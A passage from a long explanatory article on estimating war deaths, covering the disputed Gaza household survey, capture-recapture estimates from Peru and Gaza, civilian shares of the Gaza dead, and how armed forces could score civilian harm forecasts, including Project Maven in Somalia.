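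The researchers calculated the range from the variation between clusters, using a standard approximation for weighted surveys. This gave a standard error, or typical chance error, of 5,920. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 11,600, so the range is 75,200 plus or minus 11,600, or 63,600 to 86,800. The researchers state that this range reflects only sampling error and does not capture systematic biases.

Several of those biases would make the toll too low. No one could interview a household whose members had all died. The sample left out families from Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah who had moved into shelters, and they had probably lost more people than neighbours who stayed at home. The researchers counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. If death rates were higher in the closed areas, the toll would be 7 to 27 per cent higher under plausible scenarios. A 27 per cent increase would bring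 it to about 95,500, well above the top of the range.

A less visible gap is that the estimate of excess non-violent deaths ignores uncertainty in the peacetime baseline. The researchers estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths and subtracted 7,716, the number that US Census Bureau projections implied for peacetime, to get 8,540 excess deaths. The range is about 8,000 deaths wide both before and after the subtraction because the calculation treats the projection as exact. In the 2013 Iraq survey, where the baseline came from interviews, most of the uncertainty in the result came from the baseline.

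### One team and a quarter of the deaths

The main challenge to the survey came in June 2026, in a letter to the same journal by the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin. One team, Gaza9, conducted 8 per cent of the interviews but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*. Zlochin (2026), in *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll*, reports that the households Gaza9 interviewed averaged 3.7 people and that 28 per cent of their members were children, whereas Gaza's households average 5.5 people and about half the population are children. By these figures, roughly one in six people on Gaza9's lists had died violently, compared with about one in thirty on the other teams' lists.

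The survey researchers had examined this team before publication and attributed its results to where it had worked, because three of its clusters were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five were in heavily attacked areas. Interviews gave similar answers whether or not a supervisor was present. Leaving the team out lowers the estimated toll to 64,100, with a range of 54,100 to 74,100 that excludes the published figure of 75,200. The team's locations explain why it recorded so many deaths better than they explain why it recorded so few children.

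The critics also found from GPS records that teams kept to main roads. They argue that interviewers almost entirely omitted the side streets, according to *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (Eyal, 2026). The charge is awkward for Spagat, who had helped to develop the same criticism of the 2006 Iraq survey.

This objection should matter less in Gaza, at least for displaced people. A family in a tent beside a main road in Khan Younis may have lost relatives in Gaza City a year earlier, so the tent's location is a poor guide to the danger they faced. The objection applies more strongly to people still in their own homes. Even among families in tents, those who are easy to reach may differ from the others in ways nobody has measured.

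Zlochin estimates that removing Gaza9 and a second outlying team, Gaza3, would lower the toll by more than a fifth. That would leave a little under 60,000 deaths, still about 10,000 above the ministry's figure. The critics say they are not judging the ministry's accuracy. Their evidence weakens the claim that the ministry missed one violent death in three, but gives less reason to think it missed none.

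They could make this case because the survey team had posted its data and code online, which Burnham's team had not done in 2006. Both sides of the Gaza dispute can therefore recalculate the numbers they disagree about.

A complete list of people to interview does not make a survey representative if those people differ from the rest of the population. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2025) surveyed its staff in Gaza about their families and found that most of the relatives who had died violently were on the ministry's list. MSF notes that its staff do not represent the general population, and a health worker's family may well be more likely than others to get a death registered.

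### A narrow range around the wrong number

Automated estimators are more exposed to this kind of error than surveys are, because their data look complete. Israel's phone count covered nearly every phone in Gaza, so it had very little sampling error. In the invented sector from earlier, where 250 of 1,000 phones are still active, an analyst might treat the phones as a random sample of residents and calculate that 22 to 28 per cent of people remain, or 2.2 to 2.8 people in a house of ten. The crowded houses in that sector were far outside this range, with 20 people in each, and 40 when half the phones were dead.

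Data from more phones would narrow the range further without moving it any closer to 40. In the Gaza survey, it helped to recalculate the estimate after leaving out one team's data or assuming higher death rates in the closed areas. An estimator's developers could likewise vary the share of silent phones that they count as departures and recalculate.

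## Estimating war deaths from incomplete lists

Where interviewers cannot reach a representative sample of homes, researchers can use existing lists of the dead. No list from a war is complete, but if two groups compile lists separately, researchers can use the number of names that appear on both to estimate how many deaths neither group recorded. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, after the way biologists count wild animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch.

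### What each list misses

A hospital can't record a death until someone brings in the body. In 2014 a licensed doctor in Gaza filled in a form for each death with the person's name, age and cause of death, and a forensic doctor examined anyone under 60 who arrived dead, according to *The mortality in Gaza in July—September 2014*. Records like these are detailed, but they leave out people still under rubble and people whose relatives buried them without going to a hospital. Families can report these deaths if a relative survives and knows where to send the report. Obituaries on social media add more names, often without an age or a date.

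A human rights group's files depend on which killings it sets out to document and which families trust it. One example is Peru, where the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, fought the state from 1980 to 2000. According to Silvio Rendón's *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012), human rights groups and the state ombudsman had documented about 9,000 deaths before 2001 and blamed the state for more than 90 per cent of them. A truth commission then collected about 15,000 more, and in these the Shining Path was the main killer. Counting only the first set of deaths, or only the second, would have led to a wrong conclusion about who did most of the killing.

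### The two-list estimate

Suppose list A has 400 names, list B has 300, and 120 names are on both. List A therefore contains 120 of the 300 people on list B, or 40 per cent. If being on list B has nothing to do with being on list A, then A should also contain about 40 per cent of all the dead. Its 400 names are 40 per cent of 1,000, so the estimated toll is 1,000. As a formula:

total = names on A × names on B ÷ names on both

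The two lists together record 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different people, which leaves 420 whom nobody recorded.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) set out four assumptions behind this formula in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*. Both lists must cover the same set of deaths. Everyone who died must have had the same chance of appearing on a given list. Appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other. The matching of names between the lists must be free of errors.

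Each matching mistake can change the estimate by several deaths. If clerks miss 20 of the 120 shared names because the spellings differ, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200. If they wrongly match 20 pairs of different people, it falls to 857.

### Lists that record the same people

The second and third assumptions almost never hold in a war. Suppose 500 people die in a city and 500 in villages, and each of two lists records 60 per cent of the dead in the city but only 10 per cent of the dead in the villages. Each list then has 350 names, and they share about 185, because both consist mostly of people from the city. The formula gives 350 × 350 ÷ 185, or about 660 deaths instead of 1,000, because the large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

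Lists that share a source have the same effect. In the capture-recapture study *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, two of the lists drew on social media, so a protester whose death people posted about online could easily appear on both.

The bias can also go the other way. If one list covers the city well and the other covers the villages well, they share only about 60 names, and the formula gives roughly 2,040 deaths. Separate calculations for the city and the villages give the right answer in both cases, so researchers divide the dead by region, age or killer, but they can do this only where the records include those details.

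A third list lets researchers check how the first two are related. In the example with 400 and 300 names, suppose a third list has 140 names, of which 40 are also on both A and B, 40 on A only, 20 on B only and 40 on neither. These 140 people certainly died, so researchers can test the formula on them. It gives 80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120, which is too low, so lists A and B must tend to record the same people.

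The size of the tendency comes from multiplying the two pairs of numbers. For unrelated lists, "both" × "neither" would equal "only A" × "only B". Here the products are 1,600 and 800, a factor of 2. The researchers then assume that the same factor holds for everyone who is not on the third list, of whom 80 are on both A and B, 240 only on A and 160 only on B:

people on no list = 2 × (240 × 160 ÷ 80) = 960

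Including the 620 people on at least one list, the estimated toll is 1,580 instead of 1,000. This estimate assumes that the factor is the same on and off the third list, which is much weaker than assuming that the lists are unrelated. But nobody can test this assumption, because that would require knowing how many people are on no list.

### The dispute over Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission hired the statistician Patrick Ball to estimate how many people died in the war. In 2003 his team estimated 69,280 deaths, with a range of 61,007 to 77,551. That was more than three times the 21,951 deaths in the combined records. The team attributed 31,331 deaths to the Shining Path, 20,458 to the state, and most of the rest to unidentified killers.

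The team's six lists barely overlapped for the Shining Path's victims. The commission's own list contained 9,034 of the 9,336 recorded victims, while the other five lists had only 707 entries between them. Ball explains in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* that the team instead estimated the victims of both sides together, then subtracted a separate estimate of the state's victims.

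Rendón illustrates the problem with invented numbers in *La polémica sobre las cifras*. The commission records 200 victims of the state, other groups record 300, and 100 are on both lists, which gives an estimate of 600. The commission also records 300 victims of the Shining Path, whom no other group lists. Pooling both kinds of victim brings the commission's list to 500 names, while the other list stays at 300 and the overlap at 100, so the estimated total becomes 1,500. Subtracting the 600 victims of the state leaves an estimated 900 victims of the Shining Path, three times the number on record.

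In the example, the commission found one in three of the state victims known to other groups. The subtraction amounts to tripling the 300 Shining Path victims on the commission's list, which assumes that it also found one in three of all the Shining Path's victims. Rendón believes that families were readier to tell an official commission about guerrilla killings than about the state's. If so, the commission found a larger share of the Shining Path's victims, and 900 is too high. If it found 60 per cent, the answer would be 500. The same question applies to the real calculation, which used three pooled lists and 59 regions.

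Rendón then recalculated the toll from the same records. He first dropped the separate estimate for unidentified killers, who in his view were nearly all from the state or the Shining Path, and the total fell from 69,000 to 52,000. When he also used only direct estimates, from places where the lists overlapped, it fell to 32,000, and the state became the main killer. The first change is hard to justify. Victims whose killers are unknown are not among the recorded victims of either side, so estimating them separately does not count anyone twice, though it does make both sides' shares too small.

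In a 2019 article Rendón estimated 18,341 killings by the Shining Path, with a range of 15,637 to 21,045. He made direct estimates for nine regions and extrapolated to the other 50. By then there was new evidence. A Peruvian ministry had published its own list of victims in 2006, and Ball's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, matched it with the older records. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) gives the result for the Shining Path, after a statistical model had assigned a likely killer to records that lacked one:

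| Shining Path victims | Number |
|---|---|
| On both the 2003 records and the ministry's list | 4,340 |
| Only on the 2003 records | 6,294 |
| Only on the ministry's list | 9,002 |
| All recorded | 19,636 |
| On neither, by the two-list formula | 13,055 |

The recorded deaths alone exceed Rendón's central estimate. The top of his range is only about 1,400 deaths above the count, and two thirds of the ministry's names were new, so it is hard to believe that another list would have added almost no names. The two-list estimate of 32,691 is close to the commission's 31,331, but HRDAG warns against relying on the two-list estimate because the lists were not independent. Families who had already told the commission about a death may not have reported it again to the ministry, which would have made the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

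Rendón replied that the number of recorded victims, 17,687 without the assigned records, was much closer to his estimate than to the commission's. But an estimate of all deaths should be higher than an incomplete count, so being close to the count doesn't support his estimate. His criticism of the subtraction method is stronger. In 26 regions the method predicted a negative number of killings for at least one combination of lists, which is impossible, and he found that it met the commission team's own standards in only one region of 58. The method does seem to have been unsound, but his own estimate also seems to be wrong.

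### One set of records, two ranges

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, dropped the subtraction method. All three had worked on the 2003 estimate, so this was not an independent review. With the ministry's list, they could estimate the Shining Path's victims directly. Their model sorts victims into hidden groups that differ in how likely their members are to appear on each of seven lists. As it runs, it also assigns unidentified killers to one side or the other.

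The first estimate ignored geography and came to 80,562 deaths. Dividing the country into 12 regions cut the estimate of deaths attributed to the state from 33,840 to 17,621, which suggests that the lists covered some regions far better than others. The three researchers later divided some regions further. To avoid steering the result, two of them ran the calculations while the third drew the boundaries without seeing the results.

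The final model needs a prior, which is an assumption, made before looking at the data, about how likely a victim is to appear on a list. The researchers tried a diffuse prior, which treated every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely in nearly all regions, and a conservative prior, which gave slightly more weight to higher chances. Higher chances imply that fewer victims are missing from the lists.

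| Estimate | Total | State | Shining Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2003 | 69,280 | 20,458 | 31,331 |
| Rendón, 2012 | about 28,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Rendón, direct estimates only | 32,000 | 20,500 | 11,400 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, conservative prior | 58,234 | 22,331 | 33,736 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, diffuse prior | 65,958 | 29,391 | 34,267 |

The 95 per cent range is 56,741 to 61,289 with the conservative prior and 61,462 to 75,387 with the diffuse one. The two ranges do not overlap, even though they come from the same records and model. The conservative range is only a third as wide because its prior makes a stronger assumption, without any more evidence about the dead. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues recommend the lower estimate, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that a small change in the prior adds almost 8,000 deaths to the estimate.

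The choice of prior affects the estimate of killings by the state far more than the estimate for the Shining Path. The model gives a probability of almost 100 per cent that the Shining Path killed more people than the state with the conservative prior, and about 90 per cent with the diffuse one. The commission's most contested finding therefore looks more reliable than its total death toll, mainly because the ministry's list added thousands of names missing from the earlier lists.

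### The Gaza health ministry's list

Gaza's health ministry began publishing lists of the dead on 23 October 2023. Each entry has an identity number, name, sex, age at death and month of death, according to *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict*. The list of 30 June 2024 had 28,185 entries. The ministry's total for the period was 37,877 because it included unidentified bodies. Dulce Rubio and colleagues could find no public account of how the ministry compiled that total.

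Some critics suggest that the ministry inflates its figures for political reasons. Others consider the figures too low because they omit people under the rubble and people who died indirectly, for example from lack of medical care. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. Outsiders can use identity numbers to check the named entries against other registers, as the researchers on maternal health did with UN records, but they cannot check the unidentified bodies this way.

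### Three lists in Gaza

In 2025 Jamaluddine and colleagues published a capture-recapture study in The Lancet of deaths from injuries between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. They used the ministry's hospital list of 22,347 people, 7,581 deaths that families had reported to the ministry through an online form, and 3,190 obituaries from social media. Together the lists named 29,271 different people. The researchers estimated 64,260 deaths, with a range of 55,298 to 78,525, which would mean that the official total had missed 41 per cent of the deaths.

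Dulce Rubio and colleagues reprint the overlaps, and applying the two-list formula to each pair shows how much the relationship between lists matters:

| Pair of lists | Names shared | Estimated deaths | 95 per cent range for chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and family reports | 2,126 | 79,700 | 77,000–82,400 |
| Hospital and obituaries | 1,370 | 52,000 | 50,000–54,100 |
| Family reports and obituaries | 548 | 44,100 | 40,900–47,400 |

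No two of these ranges overlap, so at most one can be right. Each is much narrower than the range in The Lancet, but it reflects only random sampling error and depends on the assumption that the two lists are independent.

The obituaries can be used to check the first pair, the hospital and family lists. Of the 3,190 people with an obituary, 197 were on both lists, 1,173 only on the hospital list, 351 only on the family list and 1,469 on neither. Multiplying the first and last counts gives about 289,000, and multiplying the middle two gives about 412,000, a ratio of 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the lists share fewer names than chance would produce, probably because families tended to report deaths that the hospitals had missed. Applying the same ratio to everyone without an obituary gives about 35,400 people on no list, more than half of a total of 64,700, which is very near the published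 figure.

Dulce Rubio and colleagues used the same lists but let the chance of being recorded vary with sex, age and month of death. Some records lacked an age or a month, mostly those of people known only from an obituary. The earlier study filled these gaps with predicted values before making its estimate, while the new method gives more weight to similar complete records. The researchers used machine learning to model how the chance of being recorded varied, then corrected for the errors that such flexible models make. They estimated 59,441 deaths, with a range of 50,708 to 68,173.

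The researchers write that even their most conservative estimate implies that the official count of 37,877 missed about one death in four, which matches the bottom of their range. Their central estimate implies that the ministry missed 36 per cent, close to the 35 per cent implied by the disputed Gaza household survey for a longer period.

Their range is about a quarter narrower than the one in The Lancet, which they present as a sign of greater precision, and it may be. In a simulation with 5,000 invented deaths, ranges from the new method contained the true toll about 95 per cent of the time. When a quarter of the records had gaps and the analysts filled them with predictions first, that share was below 75 per cent. But the researchers generated the invented deaths according to the method's own assumptions, and only about 3 per cent of the real records had gaps. A simpler version of their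 estimator that treated the gaps in the same way gave 65,294, so the drop to 59,441 came from the correction step, not from better handling of missing ages.

The new range also assumes that the names were matched correctly and that the factor linking two lists is the same for deaths on the third list as for deaths missing from it. If either assumption is wrong, the whole range is in the wrong place, however narrow it is. The method also assumes that every death had some chance of being recorded. A family buried together under a house, with no surviving relative to report them or write an obituary, had almost no chance. Such deaths would push the true toll above the estimate.

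### How many of the dead were civilians

These totals do not show how many of the dead were civilians, because the ministry does not record who was a fighter. Age and sex set a rough limit on the share who were fighters. Of the people on the three Gaza lists whose details were complete, 62.8 per cent were male and 33.3 per cent were under 18. If half the children were boys, about 46 per cent of the dead were men. In May 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, put the ratio of civilians to fighters killed at close to one to one. On these lists, that ratio would require every man, including the old, and some of the women or children to have been fighters. The lists may undercount fighters, though, because armed groups could have buried some of their dead without telling a hospital.

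A better source may exist inside the Israeli military. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a classified intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database marked about 8,900 of them as dead, 7,330 for certain and 1,570 probably. The health ministry's toll was then 53,000, so the reporters calculated:

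civilian share = 1 − (fighters killed ÷ everyone killed) = 1 − (8,900 ÷ 53,000) = 83 per cent

With only the certain deaths, the share is 86 per cent.

The main objection is that 8,900 is a minimum. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the database omits fighters the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It also omits political officials, whom Israel regards as legitimate targets, although the magazine states that attacking them violates international law. Better counting therefore cannot fully settle the dispute over the civilian share, because part of it is about who counts as a civilian.

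Israel's public figures for fighters killed were much higher. The outgoing chief of staff gave 20,000 in January 2025, which would make civilians 62 per cent of the same 53,000. But a security source told +972 Magazine that earlier army figures, such as 17,000, relied largely on reports from field commanders. In one case the magazine investigated, a battalion recorded about 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", though an officer said all but two were unarmed. The database is a more credible minimum for fighters killed because it requires a specific piece of intelligence for each death it marks as certain.

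The toll of 53,000 is probably also too low, and correcting it would raise the civilian share unless most of the missing dead were fighters. If the ministry also missed 36 per cent of deaths in this period, the toll would be about 83,000, and about 80 per cent of the dead would be civilians even if 17,000 were fighters.

The army first sent the reporters a statement that did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army called the figures incorrect and said they did not match its systems, but gave no others. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) covers a separate count by the conflict monitor ACLED, which suggests that civilians made up an even higher share of deaths, about 94 per cent, in the six months from March 2025. Any such count depends on correctly identifying the fighters.

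The 83 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that all 8,900 fighters are among the ministry's 53,000 dead. The reporters could not check this because they received the database's totals without the names. The Israeli military could, because it has the names and the ministry publishes its own list. If 6,000 of the 8,900 were on the ministry's list, the ministry would have recorded about two thirds of the fighters known to be dead, and the other 2,900 would need to be added to the toll while still being counted as fighters.

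## Testing estimates against the deaths that strikes caused

To test its forecasts for individual strikes, an armed force needs the civilian harm estimate that planners recorded before each strike, the number of civilians whom investigators later found dead, and a rule for scoring the difference. A national death toll cannot show whether those forecasts were accurate. Scoring is easier than getting both numbers. Armed forces often lack one of them, and the strikes for which they have both are not a representative sample.

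### A forecast, a count and a score

Suppose planners forecast 3 deaths for each of 100 strikes. Ninety of the strikes kill nobody and ten kill 30 people each. The total is 300 deaths, as forecast, so an auditor who checked only the average would approve the estimator. Yet every forecast was wrong, by 3 deaths for ninety strikes and by 27 for the other ten.

An army that instead graded estimators by the average size of their errors would reward forecasts of zero. The planners who got the total right were off by an average of 5.4 deaths per strike. Planners who had forecast zero every time would have been right in ninety cases and wrong by 30 deaths in ten, for an average error of 3.

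Squaring the errors before averaging them removes that problem. The forecast of 3 then scores 81 and the forecast of zero scores 90, where lower is better. The planners needed to know that each strike had a one-in-ten chance of killing 30 people, which a point estimate still cannot express.

A forecast can express uncertainty as a probability, and auditors can check whether such forecasts are calibrated. If they are, about one in ten of the strikes given a 10 per cent chance of killing a civilian will do so. Calibration alone isn't enough, because planners could give all 100 strikes a 10 per cent chance and be perfectly calibrated if ten of them killed civilians, yet their forecasts wouldn't help identify those ten.

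The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the strike killed a civilian and 0 if it did not. Auditors average the score over all strikes, and a lower average is again better.

| Forecast for the 100 strikes | Brier score |
|---|---|
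| 50 per cent for every strike | 0.25 |
| 0 per cent for every strike | 0.10 |
| 10 per cent for every strike | 0.09 |
| 50 per cent for 20 strikes that include all ten deadly ones, 0 per cent for the rest | 0.05 |

If the true chance is *q* and a planner states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on *p*, so the planner does best by stating *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. It is useful because planners who want approval for a strike have a reason to understate the probability, and doing so would worsen their expected score.

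The rows for 0 and 10 per cent differ by only 0.01, although planners who said 0 per cent failed to foresee 300 deaths. The score treats a strike that killed one person the same as one that killed 30. Auditors would therefore also have to score the stated chance of larger tolls, such as at least 5 or at least 20 deaths.

Large tolls are rare, so testing forecasts of them takes many strikes. Suppose an estimator gives every strike a 1 per cent chance of killing 20 or more civilians, and the true chance is 3 per cent. In 100 strikes, about three would kill that many, instead of the one predicted. But even if the estimator were right, three or more would do so about 8 per cent of the time. In 1,000 strikes, there would be about 30 instead of 10, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

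### What the United States records after a strike

Nobody has published a test like this for the US method. The Joint Staff's study of civilian casualties recommended one in 2010. A follow-up in 2018, co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA, found that collateral damage estimation had "never been calibrated with real world data". Lewis told Defense Daily that no office was responsible for this work and no money was set aside for it. He also described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval. People crowding indoors would produce that pattern.

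Some strikes have no forecast to test. John Richardson, the general who approved the Mosul strike of March 2017, said in documents released later that planners had not made even an informal estimate for the house, partly because the snipers were within 65 metres of Iraqi troops. A test limited to strikes with a completed worksheet would leave out urgent strikes like this one, where mistakes are probably most common.

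The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) requires a command to start an assessment when it receives information that a US operation may have killed or injured civilians. Staff who took no part in the strike look for a matching operation, gather evidence from inside and outside the military, and decide whether the operation "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. If they decide it did, they report deaths and injuries separately where they can. When they cannot settle on a number, they may give a range or only an upper limit.

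That is a reasonable way to answer individual reports of harm, but it is a poor source of test data, because a strike that nobody reports may never get a count. If only six of the ten deadly strikes in the example are reported and a clerk enters zero for all the others, the record shows 180 deaths instead of 300. The forecast of 3 then looks too high, and an analyst who recalibrated the estimator on this record would lower the forecast to 1.8. To avoid this error, unassessed strikes have to be left blank in the record.

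The "more likely than not" standard causes a similar error. If ten strikes each have a 40 per cent chance of having killed 10 civilians, the official count for all ten is zero, while the expected total is 40. The standard suits its purpose of deciding what the military should acknowledge, but auditors would need the probabilities to calculate the expected total.

The Department of Defense was building a better record. Its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, adopted in August 2022, called for command systems to send the digital record of each operation to a central data platform for later reviews. The platform would probably have held planning records alongside reports of harm. The Army finished the first three of five trial versions, and the platform was due to open on 1 October 2025.

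The platform did not open. In February 2025 the Army secretary proposed abandoning the plan, and the Army stopped funding the platform although the defence secretary had announced no decision. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had completed none of the plan's 11 objectives and might not be complying with the casualty policy that federal law requires. The cuts were one cause. Hiring had also been slow, and the steering committee had not settled which offices were responsible for each task until December 2024. The under secretary for policy rejected the watchdog's call for a plan to ensure compliance.

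Besides losing the platform, the wider civilian protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed*. Central Command had argued in a memo that losing these staff would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's acting secretary had called the programme redundant. In April 2026 the under secretary proposed restoring 70 full-time posts.

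*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the Iran campaign, in which 13,629 munitions had been used. By July, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. If official investigations are the only source of outcomes, almost no forecast from that campaign can be scored.

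The Pentagon's remaining civilian protection staff have built a prototype AI assistant that analyses data on the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent. The Intercept reports no figure for its accuracy, and nobody could calculate its accuracy in war without recorded outcomes.

Existing casualty assessments can also be badly wrong. In 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 of the US military's assessments from the air war against Islamic State, and its reporter visited many of the bombed sites. In July 2016, US forces reported killing 85 fighters near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, and later acknowledged that 7 to 24 civilians might also have died. The newspaper concluded that the strike had killed more than 120 villagers who had gathered in houses away from the front line.

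Israel's forecasts for Gaza would be at least as hard to test, because its military reportedly seldom counted the civilians it had killed there.

### Strikes that nobody approved

Even complete death counts would cover only the strikes that went ahead. A casualty cut-off makes those strikes a biased sample, because a strike is more likely to be approved when its forecast is too low.

Suppose planners consider 200 buildings, and a strike on any of them would kill 18 civilians on average. The estimator is noisy but unbiased, so it forecasts 12 deaths for half of the buildings and 24 for the other half. If planners reject any strike with a forecast above 20, only the 100 strikes with forecasts of 12 go ahead. They kill 1,800 civilians against a forecast of 1,200. An auditor would conclude that the estimator's forecasts are a third too low, although its average forecast across all 200 buildings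 is exactly right.

The forecast for the hundred buildings really was too low, and it misled the commander who relied on it. But raising every forecast by half would be a mistake. It would correct the forecasts of 12 while raising those of 24 to 36, twice the true figure.

The effect grows as high forecasts stop more strikes. If senior officers approve every strike above the cut-off, as one retired officer recalled of US operations against Islamic State, all 200 strikes have outcomes and the effect disappears. Planners may also respond to a high forecast by choosing a smaller bomb or a different hour, and the deaths then result from a different strike from the one they first assessed.

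An armed force could avoid much of this problem by testing its headcounts separately from its forecasts of a weapon's effects. It would keep the estimates for strikes that were never carried out, pick some of those buildings at random, and later ask residents how many people had been inside on the night the estimate was for. The sample has to come from buildings that planners seriously considered striking, since a random sample of all buildings would include empty ones they never target. This would test the part of the estimate that goes wrong when people flee and gather, though not the forecast of the weapon's effects, and it could start before anyone had been killed.

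### Two counts of the same strike

Auditors then have to choose whose count to believe. The US air campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, allows an unusually direct comparison of two counts. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new secondary name) published the official figures in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares them with Airwars' own.

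| Yemen, spring 2025 | Official count of civilians killed | Airwars count |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | at least 84 |
| Whole campaign | 153 in 3 incidents | at least 224 in at least 30 incidents |

The two counts are close for single strikes, and in Sanaa the official count is higher. This agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, and the official assessors made no site visits and drew partly on public reporting. Most of the difference in the totals probably comes from strikes in which the military has not accepted that civilians were harmed. It was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026, at least nine months after the campaign ended.

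The choice of death count can determine whether an estimate appears too high or too low. If planners had forecast 190 civilian deaths for the campaign, their total would have been 24 per cent above the official count and 15 per cent below Airwars' minimum.

Definitions of casualties and civilians matter as much. The casualty estimate on the US worksheet includes the injured, so at Ras Isa it should be compared with the official total of 251, 80 dead and 171 injured. The military also excludes people it considers to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting rules in Somalia meant the military might count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. If it did, an estimator would seem to improve without forecasting any better.

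Official casualty records can also contain clerical errors. For a third strike in Yemen, near Saada, the official table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The table is almost certainly right, since only its figures add up to the stated total of 153.

Official counts can also change years later. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports that Amnesty International disputed this after investigating five incidents. The military at first acknowledged killing a woman and a child in an April 2018 strike near El Burr. In 2025 it added a teenage boy to the count, after civil society groups sent information and reviewers looked at the footage again.

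### Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, also looks at Somalia and tries to measure how AI affected civilian harm there. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven reached a base in the country. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, began with software that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures.

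| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153, but a difference of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in four.

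Policy changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive let US forces target anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, not only members who threatened the United States. Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even if the software stayed the same.

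The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Comparing those months with the months just after Maven arrived would be fairer, though there may be too few strikes in them to show much. The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it. Shabibi finds no evidence that the software reduced harm, which is a fair answer to advocates who say it did, but the same data are also weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. Palantir, which took over as Maven's main contractor after Google left in 2018, maintains that the technology helps to protect civilians.

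None of this tests a civilian harm estimate, because the military has not published a forecast for any of the 217 strikes. There could also have been more deaths even with a perfectly accurate estimator, if commanders had accepted higher forecasts.

Detection software can add to civilian harm without any miscount. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The surviving passenger, who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and two friends killed in the attack were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he is right, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected.

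### A range built from past errors

An armed force could use a record of past forecasts and outcomes, even a flawed record, to attach a range to its next forecast. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, produces such a range without assuming anything about how the estimator works. It needs only the estimator's past errors on cases that its developers did not use to build it.

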